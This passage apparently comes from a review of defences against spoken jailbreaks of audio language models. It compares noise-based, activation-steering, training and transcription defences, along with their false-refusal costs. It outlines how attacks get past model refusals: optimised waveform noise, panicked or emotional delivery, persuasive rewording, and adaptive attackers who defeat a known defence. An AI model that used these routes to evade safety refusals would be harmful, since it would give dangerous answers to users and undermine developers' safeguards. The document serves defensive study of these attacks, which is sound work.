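| Defence | Harmful requests answered (%) | Harmless emotional requests refused (%) | Delay (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Random noise | 14.7 | 8.4 | 50 |
| SmoothGuard, adapted for audio | 9.5 | 4.0 | 420 |
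| Pro-Guard, lite | 6.3 | 2.8 | 180 |
| Pro-Guard, full | 3.2 | 2.0 | 280 |

These results are promising, but a 2% false-refusal rate would still block 20,000 of every million harmless calls. The defences also differ by only a few requests, as the percentages match 9 out of 95 for SmoothGuard, 6 for the lite Pro-Guard and 3 for the full version.

Qian and Li call the work a pilot and say neither version is ready for deployment. They tested one tuned setting on one model and give percentages for the defended model without the underlying counts. The lite version also uses Llama Guard 3, one of the three judges that decide whether an answer is harmful, and this overlap could make the defence look better than it is. If Llama Guard misses a harmful request, it may also misjudge the answer, which then counts as harmful only if both other judges call it harmful.

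When attackers adapted to the defence, their success rate rose from the low single digits to the low teens, still well below 46.3%. Qian and Li give no exact figure and conclude only that the defence may make attacks take more effort.

Removing the check on the words weakened Pro-Guard more than removing the check on prosody did, which makes sense because all 95 requests were harmful as written. But Qian and Li do not report how well the word check works alone, so it is hard to say how much adding a tone detector would help.

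### Adding noise to the recording

Researchers designed most audio defences to stop engineered noise. An attacker with access to a model's internals creates this noise by repeatedly making tiny changes to the waveform and keeping those that bring the model closer to complying. The resulting pattern depends on precise values, so adding random noise can break it. A panicked voice doesn't depend on such a pattern and still sounds panicked with some random noise added.

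SmoothGuard, which Guangzhi Su and colleagues published in 2025, adds random noise to several copies of an input. The model answers each copy, and the system groups similar answers and replies with one from the largest group. An attack that works only on the exact original should fail on most copies. SmoothGuard had the longest delay in Qian and Li's test, probably because it runs the model several times.

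Noise worked surprisingly well on natural delivery in that test, possibly because it made the requests harder for Qwen2-Audio to understand. *SPIRIT* (Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues, 2025) found that white noise raised the share of words the model got wrong in clear speech from 2.6% to between 7.3% and 27.9%, depending on the volume. But in *ALMGuard* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2025), random noise did not protect the same model from persuasive rewordings spoken in an ordinary synthetic voice, which succeeded 47.6% of the time without noise and 50.3% with it. If poor comprehension were the whole explanation, that rate should have fallen too. The noise may therefore mask something specific to expressive voices, although the two teams may have used different amounts of it, and a long persuasive request can still be understood when a few words are lost.

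Jin and colleagues' own defence adds a carefully designed sound pattern instead of random noise. It works on a spectrogram, which records how much energy a sound has in each frequency band over time. The team first measured how strongly each of 128 bands affected refusals and how strongly it affected speech recognition:

band score = effect on refusals / effect on speech recognition

The defence uses the 48 bands with the highest scores, where a change should encourage refusals without making the words much harder to recognise. Training adjusts a single pattern in those bands until it makes the model refuse a set of spoken jailbreaks. When the model is in use, the system adds this fixed pattern to every recording.

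On Qwen2-Audio, the pattern cut the success rate of one engineered-noise attack from 86.4% to 3.1%, but persuasive rewordings still succeeded 46.2% of the time. The pattern also raised speech-recognition errors from 6.9% to 8.7% of words and lowered the quality score for ordinary answers from 6.25 to 5.69 out of 10. On another model, LLaMA-Omni, an attacker who knew the pattern and allowed for it when designing the noise still succeeded about two thirds of the time.

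Jin and colleagues did not test natural changes of delivery. Their results on rewording give reason to doubt that the pattern would work against such changes, because it doesn't trigger refusals of harmful speech in general.

### Changing the model's activations

Other defences leave the recording alone and change the activations inside the model. Djanibekov and colleagues' SPIRIT does this in three steps:

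1. Compare the model's activations for a clean recording and for the same recording with engineered noise.
2. Find the neurons whose activations differ most.
3. When a new recording arrives, replace those neurons' activations with the values that a clean version would produce.

The third step requires a clean version of the recording, which a real service wouldn't have. Djanibekov and colleagues suggest approximating it with noise-reduction software. Patching 5% of the neurons in Qwen2-Audio's language model blocked nearly all the attacks, and the quality score for ordinary answers stayed at 6.8 out of 10. However, the team measured protection with the true clean recordings and quality with the noise-reduced ones, so the two results come from different versions of the defence. They also judged attacks by looking for compliant phrases, so a meaningless answer could count as a successful defence.

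SPIRIT needs about three times the usual computation. *Your voice can jailbreak a speech model* (2025), an article from MBZUAI, the researchers' university, suggests switching SPIRIT on only when the risk is high. That would save money, but another system would first have to recognise the risky requests.

The team tested SPIRIT only on engineered noise, and it is hard to see how the defence would work on natural delivery. Noise-reduction software removes hiss but leaves the panic in the speaker's voice. A developer could create a calm copy by transcribing the request and resynthesising it in a neutral voice, but giving the model that copy directly would be simpler than patching.

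SARSteer doesn't need a clean copy. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SARSteer*, played 100 harmful spoken questions to a model, first as they were and then with the written sentence "I cannot assist with that." The average difference in activations gave them a refusal direction, much like those in the earlier experiments on refusals. Adding this direction to every input would also make the model refuse harmless questions, so they played it 100 harmless questions, found the ten main ways in which the activations varied, and removed those from the direction. The result is a vector v that they add at every layer:

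new activations = old activations + 0.1 × v

On a set of harmful spoken questions, the SARSteer defence cut Qwen2-Audio's attack success rate from 51.6% to 10.8%. It had less effect on newer models, lowering the rate from 42.0% to 31.2% on Qwen2.5-Omni and from 34.0% to 30.0% on Voxtral Mini. With SARSteer, both newer models refused only 0.8% of harmless questions with similar wording, whereas a defensive prompt called AdaShield made them refuse about 54%.

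Lin and colleagues tested SARSteer on three changes of delivery, with 50 recordings each of a celebrity accent, louder emphasis and a laughing voice. Only two of the 150 recordings, both with the laughing voice, got harmful answers without SARSteer, and none did with it. They conclude that SARSteer protects the model consistently, but it had almost nothing to improve here, so the test can't show whether it would work on Qian and Li's panicked voice.

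Studies also disagree about how much SARSteer makes models refuse harmless questions. Liao, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, rebuilt SARSteer with their own training data and tested it on Qwen2-Audio with harmless questions that sound dangerous. The undefended model already refused 36.8% of them, and SARSteer raised that rate by 41.6 percentage points. The original paper found that SARSteer improved the balance between refusing harmful questions and answering harmless ones. The different training data and test questions may explain the conflict, but a low false-refusal rate in one study still may not carry over to another.

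Liao and colleagues' own defence, AEGIS, acts only when it detects a risk. They found that activations in a model's middle layers often distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones even when the model gave a harmful answer. AEGIS therefore uses a small classifier to calculate a risk score from one middle layer. If the score is high enough, extra components in the later layers push the model towards refusing, more strongly for higher scores.

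AEGIS cut the average share of unsafe answers from 17.9% to 0.4% across six models and three sets of jailbreaks. When its training excluded the kind of jailbreak being tested, the share fell to 2.6%. Liao and colleagues call the drawback marginal, but false refusals rose by an average of 6.3 percentage points, and on Google's Gemma 4 E4B they nearly doubled, from 10.8% to 21.2%. The tests covered altered audio, disguised wording, several languages and conversations between multiple speakers. None measured the effect of emotional delivery on its own or used attackers who had adapted to the defence.

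### Safety training on varied speech

If refusals are weaker in a panicked voice because safety training contained too few panicked voices, the obvious remedy is to add more. A developer could record each harmful request in many deliveries and train the model to refuse them all. The training set would also need helpful answers to harmless requests in the same deliveries, so that the model didn't learn to refuse anyone who sounds panicked.

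Qian and Li recommend that safety training include the same text spoken in different ways, but nobody appears to have published a test of this. In the closest work, researchers train models on ordinary harmful speech or on engineered noise. Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Reshaping Representation Space to Balance the Safety and Over-rejection*, report that their training method increased refusals of harmless requests by only 0.88% on average. But they designed it for plain harmful questions, and they warn that audio jailbreaks may still be a risk.

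Later comparisons support that warning. Liao and colleagues found that this training barely reduced Qwen2-Audio's unsafe answers to altered audio, from 12.6% to 11.6%. On a set of disguised and multilingual requests, the training raised unsafe answers from 16.7% to 26.3%, and false refusals rose by 11.3 points. Lin and colleagues found that the method made the model no safer, but they used 100 examples, while the original study used about 2,100. Training on varied delivery would require several times as many recordings, since every request would have to appear in several voices.

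### Transcribing the request first

A more drastic defence is to remove the tone by giving the language model only a transcript, as a cascaded system does. This should work well against the attack that Qian and Li studied, because Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to only 4 of the 95 requests when they were presented as text, the same number as for neutral speech. On those figures, transcription would protect the model about as well as Pro-Guard, without having to decide which voices are suspicious.

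It does nothing about harmful wording, and some models are less safe with text than with speech. Fictional requests to Qwen2.5-Omni, for example, worked more often as text than in any voice that Yu and colleagues tried. Liao and colleagues tested transcription directly, by running recordings through Whisper before giving them to Qwen2-Audio:

| Kind of attack | Unsafe answers to audio (%) | Unsafe answers after transcription (%) |
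|---|---|---|
| Altered recordings | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Disguised or multilingual requests | 16.7 | 31.1 |
| Conversations between several speakers | 42.5 | 3.2 |

Transcription nearly eliminated the third kind of attack but made the second almost twice as successful, perhaps because the text was clearer to the model than the original recording. False refusals rose by 1.4 percentage points, far less than with SARSteer or a defensive prompt in the same study. None of these tests isolated emotional speech, so the evidence for transcription as a defence against tone still comes from Qian and Li's typed requests.

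Users would lose things that refusal rates don't measure. Someone who says "I'm fine" while crying would get the same reply as someone who says it cheerfully. A language learner couldn't get useful feedback on their intonation, and the model would be more likely to miss sarcasm. It would also misunderstand more requests from people whose accents the speech recogniser handles badly.

Some of the information lost in transcription also helps with safety. With only a transcript, Gemini 3 Pro would have had no sign that the would-be driver in *VoxSafeBench* was slurring. A model such as Qwen2-Audio would lose much less, because it rarely identified the speaker's tone correctly even from the audio.

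Transcription also does nothing to stop a user from asking the system's text-to-speech model for a menacing voice.

A developer could try to keep most of the benefits of tone by using the transcript to decide whether to answer and the audio to decide how. A frightened parent would get the same information as a calm one, but in a gentler voice. The system would have to process each request twice, and it would still need a separate rule for cases like the driver with slurred speech, where the voice is the only reason for caution. None of the studies described here tested this.
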